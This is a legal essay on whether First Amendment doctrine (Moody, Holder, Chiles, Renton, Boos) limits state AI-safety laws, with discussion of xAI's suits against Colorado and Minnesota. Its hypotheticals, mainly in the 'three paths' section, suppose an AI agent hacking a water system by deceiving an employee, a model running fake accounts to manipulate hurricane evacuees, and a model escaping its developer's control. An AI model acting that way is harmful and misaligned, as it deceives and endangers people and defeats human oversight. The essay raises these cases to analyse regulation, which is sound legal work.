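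Barthold's 2026 paper for TechFreedom defends both developers' rights as editors and the public's right to receive information. These rights protect against different duties. An editor can object when the state dictates training data or what a model must refuse, even before the model has any users. Readers can object only when they lose access to something, which may happen under a release condition or an order to shut down a chatbot they already use, but not under a private safety test.

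### What the justices said about algorithms in Moody

The comparison with editors depends on *Moody*, which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited large social media companies' power to remove or demote posts. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, reasoned that Facebook and YouTube express themselves when they apply their own content standards to decide what appears in their main feeds, even though algorithms do much of the sorting. In a footnote, she said the opinion did not address algorithms that respond solely to users' behavior and apply no independent standards.

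Justice Amy Coney Barrett supplied the fifth vote for this discussion of feeds, but she wrote separately about AI. She imagined a company that tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and lets the model decide which posts qualify. She doubted that a person would then have made the expressive choice that the First Amendment protects. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, had a similar concern because even a model's programmers may not understand its decisions. Four justices therefore left open whether to treat an AI system's choices differently from a human editor's.

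These opinions suggest separating the stages of training. In pretraining, the first stage, developers select the text but do not choose what the model learns from it. In later fine-tuning, they write sample answers, rank the model's outputs and penalize answers they dislike. A developer that trains its model to discuss abortion neutrally applies a standard of its own, much as Facebook does, so *Moody* supports the developer's claim to control that choice.

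A developer that trains its model to refuse weapons questions is also applying a standard. A law that prescribed those refusals would therefore look more like an order to an editor than a requirement only to measure the model's abilities would. There is no obvious objection under *Moody* to requiring developers to protect model weights from theft.

### xAI v. Weiser

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court to challenge Senate Bill 24-205, a 2024 law on "high-risk" AI systems that was due to take effect on June 30. The law covered systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about, for example, jobs, loans, housing and insurance. It required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination," meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such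 as race, age or disability. The definition excluded using AI to widen an applicant pool to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." A violation could cost $20,000.

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that every choice the company makes in developing its Grok model is expressive. It gives an example from basketball. A model trained on ordinary text might call Nikola Jokić of the Denver Nuggets the best player, because the text often connects him with the sport. A developer from Oklahoma City who disliked the Nuggets could fine-tune the model on selected data until it named Shai Gilgeous-Alexander instead. xAI says it makes more serious choices of this kind to keep Grok "maximally truth-seeking," including an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated.

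xAI says Colorado's duty would force it to change those choices. It cites research that proposes balancing a training sentence such as "he worked as an engineer" with "she worked as an engineer." It adds that users would lose the answers Grok would otherwise have given, and it relies on *Lamont*, the communist propaganda case, to argue that they have a right to receive them.

Finally, the complaint argues that the law is content-based because it regulated output used in decisions about jobs and housing but not output about protein folding or computer code. It also argues that the law is viewpoint-based because it allowed unequal treatment that promoted diversity while discouraging other kinds. A separate claim challenges the law's disclosure rules, and others rely on the Commerce, Due Process and Equal Protection Clauses.

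The basketball example works for fine-tuning, but it does not show that every development choice is expressive. Choosing a cooling system for the data center is also part of building Grok. It is also not obvious that xAI had to change Grok to comply. The duty covered a system's "intended and contracted uses," and xAI's consumer terms already prohibited high-stakes automated decisions about people, while its business terms did not expressly prohibit them. Colorado could have argued that xAI might meet part of its duty by restricting how business customers used Grok, without changing Grok's answers.

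If a law is content-based because it covers hiring but not protein folding, a bioweapons testing duty might also be content-based because it covers biology but not hiring. Colorado reasonably answered that its duty depended on what a business used the output for. The same list of applicants could fall under the law if an employer used it to choose among them, but not otherwise. A state defending a bioweapons test would similarly need to tie the test to a capability that causes harm, rather than to biology as a whole.

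### The Justice Department's different theory

On April 24 the US Department of Justice joined the suit on xAI's side. This was its first intervention in a case against a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts government discrimination. It alleged that Colorado was both compelling developers to discriminate and permitting them to discriminate for the sake of diversity, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues' *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

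The choice of an equal protection theory has a procedural explanation. Federal law lets the United States join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public, according to the court's order reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. A victory on this theory would do little for developers who object to frontier safety duties, because a duty to prevent mass deaths does not require anyone to treat people differently by race or sex. A judge could also accept the department's argument without deciding whether building a model is speech.

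### A pause, a new law and no ruling

Colorado agreed to pause enforcement instead of defending the law in court at this stage, and a magistrate judge ordered the pause on April 27. The order bars the attorney general from investigating or penalizing violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. The pause also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. xAI must file its request within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules, and may amend its complaint.

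On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189. It dropped the duty of reasonable care and the mandatory risk-management programs and impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. The new law focuses on disclosure when automated systems influence decisions that go against people. It also gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

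The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules before then. He published a draft in August. In late October, business groups asked him to revise it and complained that they would have too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. No final rules had been found by early December. The court's docket, last updated on November 16, listed no injunction request from xAI.

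The case is therefore still open, but the duty that prompted xAI's main speech argument no longer exists. xAI can challenge the new disclosure rules, and the court might resolve that challenge without deciding whether designing Grok is expression.

A second xAI suit has not resolved the question either. In July 2026 the company challenged a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which adds realistic intimate body parts to pictures of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that a federal judge denied a preliminary injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

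### Deaths and damage versus contested views

Colorado had some basis for defending its original duty. *Sorrell* uses a ban on race-based hiring as an example of a law that burdens speech only incidentally, and Colorado aimed to prevent unlawful treatment of people seeking jobs, loans and homes. The state was most vulnerable on the diversity exemption. A court applying it would have had to distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable reasons for treating groups differently. Americans disagree sharply on that subject, and xAI wanted Grok to give its own answers about it.

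SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by thresholds for casualties and property damage. If a legislature used that definition in a care duty against catastrophic harm, people with opposite politics could agree on whether a disaster had crossed one. They might argue about whether the model contributed to the deaths and whether the developer had been careless, but a judge could resolve both disputes without deciding which opinions a model should express.

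The developer would also have more ways to comply. It could protect the weights from theft, limit what an agent can do on outside computers, or investigate users who appear to be planning an attack. If xAI is right about Colorado's duty, a developer could meet that duty only by changing the model or its answers.

Physical harm does not remove the problem completely. A court could still find a developer careless solely because of its model's written advice, and a legislature could undermine a neutral definition with its own findings. If those findings said that chatbots were spreading ideas "in conflict with the goals of the state," a developer would rely on *Sorrell* to challenge the law.

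Suppose a state adds "serious loss of public trust in elections" to the catastrophic harms covered by its AI safety duty. A model might cause such a loss by inventing a scandal or by accurately describing a fault in a voting machine. To enforce the duty, officials would have to decide how much voters ought to trust elections and which answers had wrongly reduced that trust. The developer would have a strong case for strict scrutiny of that item, even if the court left the duty in force for deaths and property damage.

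## Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project: conduct rules triggered by information

*Sorrell* left open whether a government may restrict truthful information because it would help someone commit a crime. A year earlier, in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court had let Congress punish people for teaching certain skills to terrorist groups. That result helps a state that wants AI models to refuse requests for weapons instructions, but the reasoning is more useful to developers because the Court first rejected the government's claim that it was only regulating conduct.

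### Teaching law to a terrorist group

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a foreign group the State Department has designated a terrorist organization. Much of this support is plainly conduct, such as supplying money, explosives or a place to stay. But the term also covers "training," which means teaching a specific skill, and "expert advice" based on specialized knowledge.

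The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights group, wanted to work with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which was fighting the Turkish government. It planned to teach PKK members how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully and how to petition the United Nations. Prosecutors had not charged anyone, but the human rights group feared they would, so it and several other plaintiffs sued.

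The government asked the Court to apply the *O'Brien* test. Chief Justice John Roberts declined, because the law allowed or forbade the group's conversations with the PKK depending on what the group said. The law made it a crime to teach the PKK how to petition the United Nations, but not to give a talk that conveyed only general knowledge. Roberts wrote that the law might be aimed at conduct, but here "the conduct triggering coverage under the statute consists of communicating a message." The government therefore had to meet a more demanding standard than *O'Brien*'s. The Court has since described that standard as strict scrutiny, though the 2010 opinion did not call it that.

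Roberts relied on *Cohen v. California* (1971). Paul Cohen had worn a jacket reading "Fuck the Draft" in a Los Angeles courthouse, and California convicted him of disturbing the peace. People usually break such a law by brawling or making noise, but Cohen had done neither. The Court reversed his conviction because the state objected only to the words on the jacket.

### Why the ban survived

Unlike Cohen, the Humanitarian Law Project lost, by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. Roberts accepted the government's view that even peaceful help could lead to violence. A group that receives free training can spend its own money on weapons. It might open negotiations only to gain time to recover from a defeat. EBSCO's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2023) emphasizes the concern that outside help could also make the group look legitimate, which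 would help it raise funds and find recruits. The Court did not demand hard proof of these effects, because Congress and the State Department were making predictions about national security and foreign affairs.

Roberts stressed that the law still let the plaintiffs praise the PKK, join it and campaign for its causes, as long as they acted independently of it. He did not suggest that Congress could restrict independent speech, even speech that benefited terrorists, or ban support for domestic groups in the same way.

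Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, agreed that fighting terrorism was a compelling interest but saw little evidence that this ban served it. He could not see how teaching a group to petition the United Nations would free up money for bombs, as a donation does. He also thought the argument about legitimacy had no limit, since independent praise can make a group look legitimate too. He would have read the statute to punish such teaching only if the teacher knew or intended that it would assist terrorism.

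### When a private lawsuit depends on a message

Courts apply similar reasoning when one private party sues another under a general law. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the magazine printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described drunken sex with his mother. A jury rejected his libel claim because it found that nobody would take the advertisement as fact, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that a public figure suing for emotional distress over such a publication must show that it contained a false statement of fact and that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

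*Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) offers a way to test whether a message caused the injury. Members of a Kansas church picketed near a Marine's funeral with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers," and the Marine's father sued. The Court observed that people standing in the same place with "God Bless America" signs would not have been liable. The father's claim therefore depended on what the signs said, and the Court ruled for the picketers because they were speaking about public issues from public land.

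Unlike an insult, weapons instructions do no harm until someone uses them. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is a closer comparison. In 1993 James Perry, who had bought a manual for contract killers called *Hit Man*, followed many of its instructions in murdering three people in Maryland. The victims' relatives sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not prevent a trial, because the book taught readers how to kill instead of merely arguing for killing. The publisher later settled.

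*Rice* is of limited value to a state because Paladin made an unusual concession. For the purposes of its motion, it accepted that it had intended criminals to use the book and that it had helped Perry. The court warned that the First Amendment might bar liability if a publisher could merely foresee that someone might misuse its information. Similarly, under a 1999 federal statute, teaching someone to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction is a crime only if the teacher intends the teaching to further a violent federal crime or knows that the student plans one. An AI developer that trains its model to refuse weapons requests intends the opposite of what Paladin conceded, even if a determined user gets past the refusals.

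### Chiles v. Salazar: treatment that consists of talk

The Supreme Court returned to *Cohen* and *Holder* in *Chiles v. Salazar*, the conversion therapy case decided on March 31, 2026. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor, used no drugs or physical methods. She challenged Colorado's ban only as it applied to her conversations with minors, not its ban on physical techniques such as electric shocks. The lower courts had treated these conversations as professional conduct and applied rational-basis review.

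Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, asked whether the state "regulates speech in the case at hand," even if it usually regulates conduct. The same statute can therefore regulate conduct when a therapist applies a shock and speech when a therapist talks. Colorado compared its ban to informed-consent laws, which control what doctors tell patients. Gorsuch answered that those laws apply alongside a separate physical act, such as surgery, that would be an assault without consent, and that no such act accompanied Chiles's talk. She also was not helping her clients do anything illegal, and Colorado conceded that an unlicensed life coach could give them the same advice.

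The Court sent Chiles back for strict scrutiny and strongly hinted that the ban would fail, as SCOTUSblog reported. NetChoice, an internet trade group, declared the "labeling game" over. That is right about labels, but it goes too far if it means that no conduct rule can ever reach words. The Court said strict scrutiny does not apply to restrictions on offers to sell contraband, because such speech is bound up with a crime. A request for help making a nerve agent is much more closely connected to a crime than anything the Court discussed in Chiles.

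Gorsuch also refused to combine the traditions of licensing, informed consent and malpractice into a new category of less protected speech. A state regulating AI would probably also fail if it combined old rules about aiding crime, exporting weapons and keeping secrets into a category called "dangerous knowledge." But he distinguished Colorado's ban from an ordinary malpractice suit, in which a patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. That requirement can leave "breathing room for protected speech."

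Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with the result because Colorado had favored one side of a debate. She thought a law that restricted a subject without favoring any opinion would present a harder question, since courts sometimes relax their scrutiny when there is no realistic danger that officials are suppressing ideas. A rule against explaining how to produce a nerve agent might qualify for relaxed scrutiny, because it applies regardless of the speaker's views. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, would have deferred to the state, arguing that it should keep its power over medical treatment when a professional delivers the treatment in words. Even with Jackson's vote, only three justices would support Kagan's approach.

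### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota has made the most direct argument so far that a state regulates conduct when it bans something an AI product can do. Its ban on nudification tools, which xAI is challenging, applies to the companies that provide them. Other laws on fake sexual images usually punish the people who make the images (Fortune, 2026). Minnesota's penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch.

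xAI calls the law a content-based restriction on speech. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) answers that it regulates only "whether a technical tool can have a certain feature." The brief cites *Corley* and the Third Circuit's decision on gun files. It also borrows a comparison from a 2024 appeals court opinion about software that defeats copy protection, in which the judges thought trafficking in such software was no more expressive than selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores. xAI itself calls its image generator a tool and attributes the pictures to users, so Minnesota argues that the company is not speaking at all.

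The statute's own definition weakens the conduct argument. An image counts only if it is "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" that the body part belongs to the person shown. A cartoon does not count, nor does a picture with an added hat. The state must therefore look at what the picture shows and what a viewer would conclude from it, whereas a lock pick opens a door regardless of what anyone believes. The *Snyder* comparison leads to the same conclusion, because a tool that edited images in the same way with the same software would be lawful if it added only hats.

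Minnesota has a better answer if a court treats the images as speech. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) argues that many of them are child sexual abuse material, obscenity or sexual images shared without consent, which the state says the First Amendment does not protect. Because xAI challenged the whole law, it has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Minnesota objects that xAI mentions harmless uses, such as making dinosaur coloring pages, without saying how common they are. A state defending a weapons rule could not rely on a similarly established category of unprotected speech that covers instructions, although it could argue that some answers are integral to a crime.

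The state also says that xAI cannot assert the rights of users who want nude images, because xAI's rules forbid such images and it has sued users who evaded its safeguards. Other states could make the same argument against AI developers that already prohibit help with weapons. But a developer could object on behalf of biology students whose ordinary questions a mandatory filter would block, because the developer wants to serve those users.

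The trial judge denied a preliminary injunction without discussing whether xAI was likely to win its speech claim. On October 2, 2026, the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI pursues its case, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order is encouraging for xAI but temporary, and no appellate ruling on the conduct argument was known by early December.

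### Worked example: three rules about weapons instructions

Suppose a state wants to stop AI models from giving usable instructions for biological weapons. It could require developers to test for this ability, require them to keep safeguards on, or fine them when a model gives such instructions. Assume a court treats a model's answers as speech by the developer or as information that users have a right to receive. If Salib is right that the answers are nobody's speech, a developer could rely on *Holder* only by asserting its users' rights.

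A developer breaks the testing rule by skipping the test, regardless of what output the model would have produced, so *Holder* adds little to the *O'Brien* analysis of that rule.

**The safeguard rule.** Suppose the law requires a filter that blocks detailed laboratory instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. A developer that switches the filter off breaks the law even if no user ever asks about pathogens, so the state can argue that it is regulating a safety feature, like the guard on a saw. But the filter works by keeping information from readers. To comply, the developer would have to separate general biology from specific, usable skills, which is very close to the distinction that made the law in *Holder* depend on content. A court would probably conclude that communicating information is already the trigger.

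A state could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring safeguards that do not depend on particular answers. It could require developers to secure their weights, check the identity of customers who connect a model to laboratory equipment, and keep logs that help investigators trace an attack. It could also require reasonable precautions against misuse and let the developer choose them. The law would then not prescribe a filter, though many developers would still choose one because it is cheap.

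A rule that fines a developer when its model gives a user a laboratory protocol, but not when it gives the same user a poem, is plainly triggered by communicating information. Relabeling the answer would not help the state after *Chiles*, so the state would have to defend the rule under strict scrutiny or show that the answers fall within an exception, such as the one for speech integral to a crime.

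### Would Holder save the rule?

A state could argue that its interest is stronger than the government's was in *Holder*. If Congress may stop a human rights group from teaching the PKK to petition the United Nations, a legislature may stop an AI model from giving strangers instructions for making a plague. The link to violence is also more direct, because a working protocol is part of making a weapon, whereas the *Holder* plaintiffs were teaching an alternative to violence. The 2024 Lawfare article defending SB 1047 says that the capabilities the bill covers would almost certainly count as speech integral to crime or as material help to foreign terrorists.

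*Holder* does not clearly support a rule that applies to every user. The law in that case covered help to organizations the government had already designated as terrorist, and the speaker had to know whom it was helping. A chatbot's developer usually doesn't know whether a user is a terrorist or a graduate student, and most people who ask about pathogens intend no harm. Answering questions from the public also looks more like the independent speech that Chief Justice Roberts said the law did not cover than like work coordinated with the PKK.

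A state would also find it harder to get the deference that Congress received in *Holder* and *TikTok*. A federal rule supported by classified evidence about weapons programs would have a better chance than the same rule from California. Either government would have to explain why less restrictive measures are not enough. A developer might propose that companies selling custom DNA screen their customers and orders instead. The government would then need evidence that a capable model could help people evade that screening or make weapons without ordering DNA.

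A narrow rule might still survive First Amendment scrutiny. It could cover only specific instructions that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties, exclude information that ordinary people can easily find, as SB 1047 did, and let vetted scientists use an unfiltered model. Excluding easily found information would protect textbook biology, but the rule would then restrict only information that is hard to get elsewhere. For that information, the safety argument is strongest, but a legitimate researcher without access to the unfiltered model would also lose the most.

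The legislature would also have to decide what the developer must have known. Fining a developer for every forbidden answer, however hard it had tried to prevent them, would raise the same problem as the bookseller ordinance in *Smith v. California*. A penalty for a developer that learned its filter had failed, knew that people were using the model to plan attacks, and kept the model running would be much closer to *Rice*. A care duty that imposed damages only after an attack, on proof that the model's instructions had contributed to it, would leave more of the breathing room that Gorsuch found in malpractice law, but with the drawback that the first case would come after people had died.

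## Renton and Boos: whether the harm comes from the message

A state can accept that an AI model's answers are speech and still argue that it is regulating the harm they cause, not the answers themselves. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about adult cinemas in *Renton* (1986) and rejected one about protest signs in *Boos* (1988). A mugging outside a cinema does the same harm whatever film is playing, but a sign can insult a diplomat only if he reads it. An AI agent that breaks into a network is more like the mugging, while a chatbot that talks people into something is more like the sign. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon is harder to classify.

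### Adult cinemas in Renton

In 1981 Renton, Washington, a city near Seattle, had no adult cinemas but banned them near homes, churches, parks and schools. A company then bought two downtown theaters to show adult films, and sued the city.

In *Renton v. Playtime Theatres, Inc.* (1986), seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to uphold Renton's ordinance, even though it singled out cinemas by the content of their films. Justice Rehnquist wrote that the city's "predominate" concerns were the cinemas' "secondary effects" on the neighborhood, such as crime and falling property values. The Court therefore reviewed the ordinance as if it were content-neutral. Rehnquist reasoned that a city that objected to the films would have tried to close the cinemas or limit their number, whereas Renton left 520 acres where they could open.

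The city of Renton relied on Seattle's experience rather than doing its own study of the problem. The Court accepted this because the city could reasonably believe the evidence was relevant. A state regulating AI agents could similarly cite break-ins that happened elsewhere.

Justice William Brennan, dissenting, doubted the city's account of its motives. The ordinance did not cover adult bookstores or massage parlors, and the city had added its list of reasons only after the lawsuit began. One of those reasons concerned people's attitudes rather than crime. The city said that adult businesses on main streets caused "a loss of sensitivity to the adverse effect of pornography upon children."

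### Signs outside embassies

A 1938 federal law for Washington, D.C., banned signs within 500 feet of an embassy if they tended to bring its government into "public odium" or "public disrepute." In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Boos v. Barry* (1988), protesters wanted to carry signs reading "RELEASE SAKHAROV" outside the Soviet embassy and "STOP THE KILLING" outside Nicaragua's. The law's defenders cited *Renton* and said their real concern was a secondary effect, the country's duty under international law to protect diplomats' dignity.

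Justice O'Connor answered that "listeners' reactions to speech" are not secondary effects. The government relied on the insult, though it could have relied on congestion, blocked entrances or the embassy's security. She added that Renton's ordinance would have been content-based if the city had wanted to spare cinema viewers psychological damage from the films. Only two justices joined this part of her opinion, but Justices Brennan and Marshall agreed that listeners' reactions are not secondary effects, so five of the eight justices who took part held that view.

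The sign ban failed strict scrutiny, partly because Congress had protected diplomats in the rest of the country with a milder law against intimidating, coercing, threatening or harassing them. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a separate clause that let police break up crowds near embassies. An appeals court had narrowed that clause to crowds that threatened an embassy's security or peace.

### Kennedy's limit

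Los Angeles barred adult bookstores and video arcades from sharing a building. In *City of Los Angeles v. Alameda Books* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to let the city continue defending the rule. Justice Kennedy, who cast the deciding vote, wrote separately to limit the doctrine.

He defined secondary effects as those "unrelated to the impact of the speech on its audience," such as pollution from a newspaper plant or a view blocked by a billboard. Changing minds and prompting actions are speech's primary effects.

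Kennedy added that a city may not reduce the side effects of speech by suppressing the speech. Suppose two neighboring adult stores together attract 100 customers a day, enough to draw thieves. If the city separates the stores, each might keep 49 customers, and the thieves might leave. The city would then have greatly reduced crime with little effect on speech. But it could not justify driving away half the customers on the ground that doing so would also cut crime by half.

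For AI, Kennedy's reasoning favors precise remedies. If a model can hack, a state could require its developer to restrict the commands it runs on outside computers, and people could still read its answers. Forbidding the model's release would also prevent the hacking, but people would lose access to the answers. Kennedy was discussing laws that identify speech by its content, so his limit does not directly apply to a release condition that ignores content.

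### Does the doctrine reach beyond adult businesses?

Officials have tried to extend the secondary effects doctrine. *Secondary Effects Doctrine*, an encyclopedia article from Middle Tennessee State University, describes a federal judge in Kentucky who used it to uphold a high school dress code, on the theory that the code was aimed at gang activity and violence. A petition quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy in 2025 asked the Supreme Court to overrule or limit *Renton*, complaining that some lower courts had taken it "far afield" from zoning.

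The Supreme Court has extended the secondary effects doctrine mainly within adult entertainment. In *Erie v. Pap's* (2000), it applied the doctrine to a public nudity ban that covered nude dancing. In *RAV v. St. Paul* (1992), it refused to use the doctrine to save an ordinance against cross burning and other symbols of bigotry. It has also left some uses of the doctrine's reasoning unexamined, declining to review a Georgia strip club tax that funds work against child trafficking (Koklanaris 2025, *Justices Pass On Free Speech Challenge To Ga. Strip Club Tax*). Justice Kennedy had written that a city may not impose a content-based tax to reduce secondary effects, and declining to hear a case does not endorse the lower court's decision.

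*Reed*, the 2015 sign case, put the doctrine in doubt by holding that a harmless motive cannot make a law neutral if it is content-based on its face, which is close to what *Renton* had allowed. In *Wacko's Too, Inc. v. City of Jacksonville* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit considered a city's effective ban on erotic dancers under 21, which was meant to combat sex trafficking. The court called the question close but followed its older precedents and applied intermediate scrutiny, noting that the Third, Fifth and Seventh Circuits had also declined to read *Reed* as ending the *Renton* doctrine. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote in a concurrence that *Reed*'s logic cast "serious doubt" on the doctrine. He was blunter outside adult entertainment, writing that "the government-motive test is dead" in *Scott v. City of Daytona Beach* (2026), an Eleventh Circuit case that struck down limits on panhandling.

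A state should therefore not expect *Renton* to save an AI law whose wording singles out what chatbots say, because a good motive is no longer enough. Even a law with neutral wording is at risk under *Boos*. The Supreme Court repeated in *TikTok* that such a law is content-based if the state cannot justify it without referring to the content of speech.

### Three paths from a model to a disaster

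On the first path, the model itself acts. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a water company's network and changes the chemical dose, and hundreds of people fall ill. Nobody has to read the agent's commands for this to happen, so the harm does not depend on communicative impact. The state does not even need *Renton*, which dealt with films that were speech, because a command to a computer is not speech under *Corley*, the DVD case.

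Some autonomous crimes involve messages. The agent might get into the network by emailing an employee a convincing request for a password. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the bill's list of crimes a model might commit without human oversight includes extortion and "theft by false pretense." Victims of both crimes suffer because they understand what the model tells them. The harm therefore depends on a message, but a state can still regulate such conduct because the First Amendment does not protect fraud or extortion.

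On the second path, the model informs a person who then acts. For example, a user might ask how to synthesize a nerve agent, follow the steps and release it in a subway. The hardest of the three questions is whether this harm depends on communicative impact.

On the third path, the model changes what people believe. Suppose that, as a hurricane approaches, a model running thousands of fake social media accounts convinces residents that the evacuation order is a hoax, and sixty people stay home and drown. The deaths are physical harm, but they happened only because people believed what they read, so the harm depends entirely on communicative impact. A state that regulated the posts for that reason would face strict scrutiny unless the posts fell within an exception such as fraud. A rule against operating thousands of fake accounts, whatever they post, would have a better chance of being upheld.

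### Are instructions like a key?

People who compare dangerous instructions to a key or a lock pick have a good reply to *Boos*. The harm in that case came from what O'Connor called the "emotive impact" of speech, which the sign outside the embassy had as soon as the diplomat read it. A synthesis protocol has very little emotive impact and harms nobody until someone carries it out. The state's reason for restricting it does not depend on whether the reader finds it persuasive, offensive or dull.

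The other side answers that a person has to read and understand the protocol before it can do harm, as with other speech. Barthold argues that AI outputs deserve protection because "what matters is the effect on the reader, not the origin of the text." Here, the reader learns something. Kennedy's definition also supports this side, because teaching is an impact on an audience. Someone who sees the protocol as a key or tool could object that Kennedy spoke of speech that *prompts* action, while instructions help someone who has already decided to act. But Kennedy excluded every effect related to the audience, not only persuasion.

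For written advice, the second argument is stronger. Unlike a key, which a burglar can use without knowing how locks work, a protocol is useless to a would-be poisoner who cannot understand it. If the model gets two crucial temperatures wrong, the protocol may not work, and the state has much less reason to object. The state's objection therefore depends on what the text says and on somebody understanding it.

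The comparison with a key works better when the user does not have to understand the output. A model might write a malicious program that the user runs, or a file that controls what a laboratory machine makes. *Corley* supports treating these outputs as functional, even if a person has to start the program. Real assistance will often combine functional output with explanation. A model might produce the machine's file and then explain why the experiment failed, and the user would have to understand only the explanation.

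Even if written instructions count as speech, a state could still invoke the exception for speech integral to a crime or try to satisfy strict scrutiny.

### One definition for all three paths

Suppose a state requires developers to take reasonable care that their models do not "contribute to more than 50 deaths." The wording is neutral, but the duty covers the poisoned water, the nerve agent and the hurricane. If the state sued over the hurricane deaths, it would have to prove that the model's posts persuaded people to stay. It would then be punishing a message, as California did under its disturbing-the-peace law in *Cohen v. California*.

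The developer could bring an as-applied challenge to that suit without disturbing the duty to keep agents out of water systems. A facial challenge would be harder to win, because many of the duty's applications have nothing to do with messages. But the breadth of the definition would still affect speech, since a developer unsure which deaths might count could train its model to avoid disputed questions about evacuations or vaccines. A developer could also argue that fear of persuasion was one of the legislature's reasons for the law, which would raise the question about mixed reasons that *TikTok* left open.

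Separate definitions make it easier for a court to save part of a law. In *Boos* the Court struck down one clause of a statute and upheld the next. SB 53 lists weapons assistance, autonomous crimes and loss of control separately and does not list persuasion, so a court could block a duty as applied to weapons advice and leave it in force for the rest. If the law used a single broad phrase instead, the court would have to narrow the wording itself. The protesters in *Boos* pointed out that federal courts can narrow a state law this way only if the narrower reading is reasonable and readily apparent.

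The exception for publicly available information in SB 53's weapons item helps the state by reducing the burden on speech. But to apply the exception, an official has to compare the model's answer with published sources, and a developer could cite that comparison against the state as proof that the item concerns information.

### Defining harm without a message

O'Connor preferred the milder diplomat-protection law because it covered "any activity, including speech, that has the prohibited effects." A legislature can do the same by naming both a physical event and the way a model brings it about, since the hurricane example shows that naming the event alone is not enough.

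| Definition of harm | What the state would have to prove | Does the harm depend on a message? |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into computers and causes major damage | The access and the damage | No, unless it got in by deceiving someone |
| A model escapes its developer's control | That the developer could no longer stop it | Usually not |
| A machine carries out a model's output and makes a weapon | What the machine did | Usually not |
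| A model gives expert help with a weapon | What the model provided and how it helped | Yes, if the help is written advice |
| A model contributes to more than 50 deaths | How the deaths came about | Sometimes |
| A model manipulates public opinion | What people came to believe, and why | Yes |

A law limited to the first three definitions would be the easiest to defend, but it would not cover a user who learns from a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. A legislature that wants to cover that case could put weapons advice in a separate section with narrower wording and its own supporting evidence. If a court struck down that section, the duties aimed at autonomous attacks and loss of control could remain in force.

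## Compliance programs in finance, drugs, nuclear power and research

California, New York and Illinois have all made the protocol duty the core of their frontier AI laws. Banks, drug makers and nuclear plant operators have worked under similar duties for decades and have rarely argued that they violate the First Amendment. A state defending SB 53 would point to that record, which supports rules about security and testing much better than rules about what a company tells people.

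### Five compliance programs

| Program | What the company must have | Who is responsible | How someone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-money-laundering programs (Bank Secrecy Act) | Internal policies and controls, staff training, transaction records | A compliance officer | Independent testing of the program |
| Investment advisers' compliance rule (Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC) | Written policies to prevent violations of the advisers' law | A chief compliance officer | A review at least once a year |
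| Drug manufacturing practice rules (FDA) | Written production and testing procedures, batch records | A quality control unit | Laboratory tests of each batch |
| Nuclear quality assurance (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, long-standing criteria) | Documented instructions, a test program, quality records | Quality staff with enough independence from cost and schedule | Periodic audits by people not responsible for the work |
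| Chemical risk management plans (Environmental Protection Agency) | A hazard assessment, and for the riskier processes operating procedures and equipment tests | A qualified person or position | For those processes, an audit at least every three years |

These rules let companies write much of the detail themselves and then hold them to it. A drug manufacturer must follow its own written procedures and record and justify any departure from them. If it breaks the manufacturing rules, federal law treats its drugs as adulterated even if they have no defect. Banks also face penalties for a poor program. In 2024, TD Bank's American businesses pleaded guilty to charges that included failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program, and the bank agreed to pay about $3 billion.

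Under the drug rules, a manufacturer must test each batch before shipping it and reject any batch that fails. This release condition raises no speech problem because aspirin expresses nothing and works the same way whether or not the patient reads the label.

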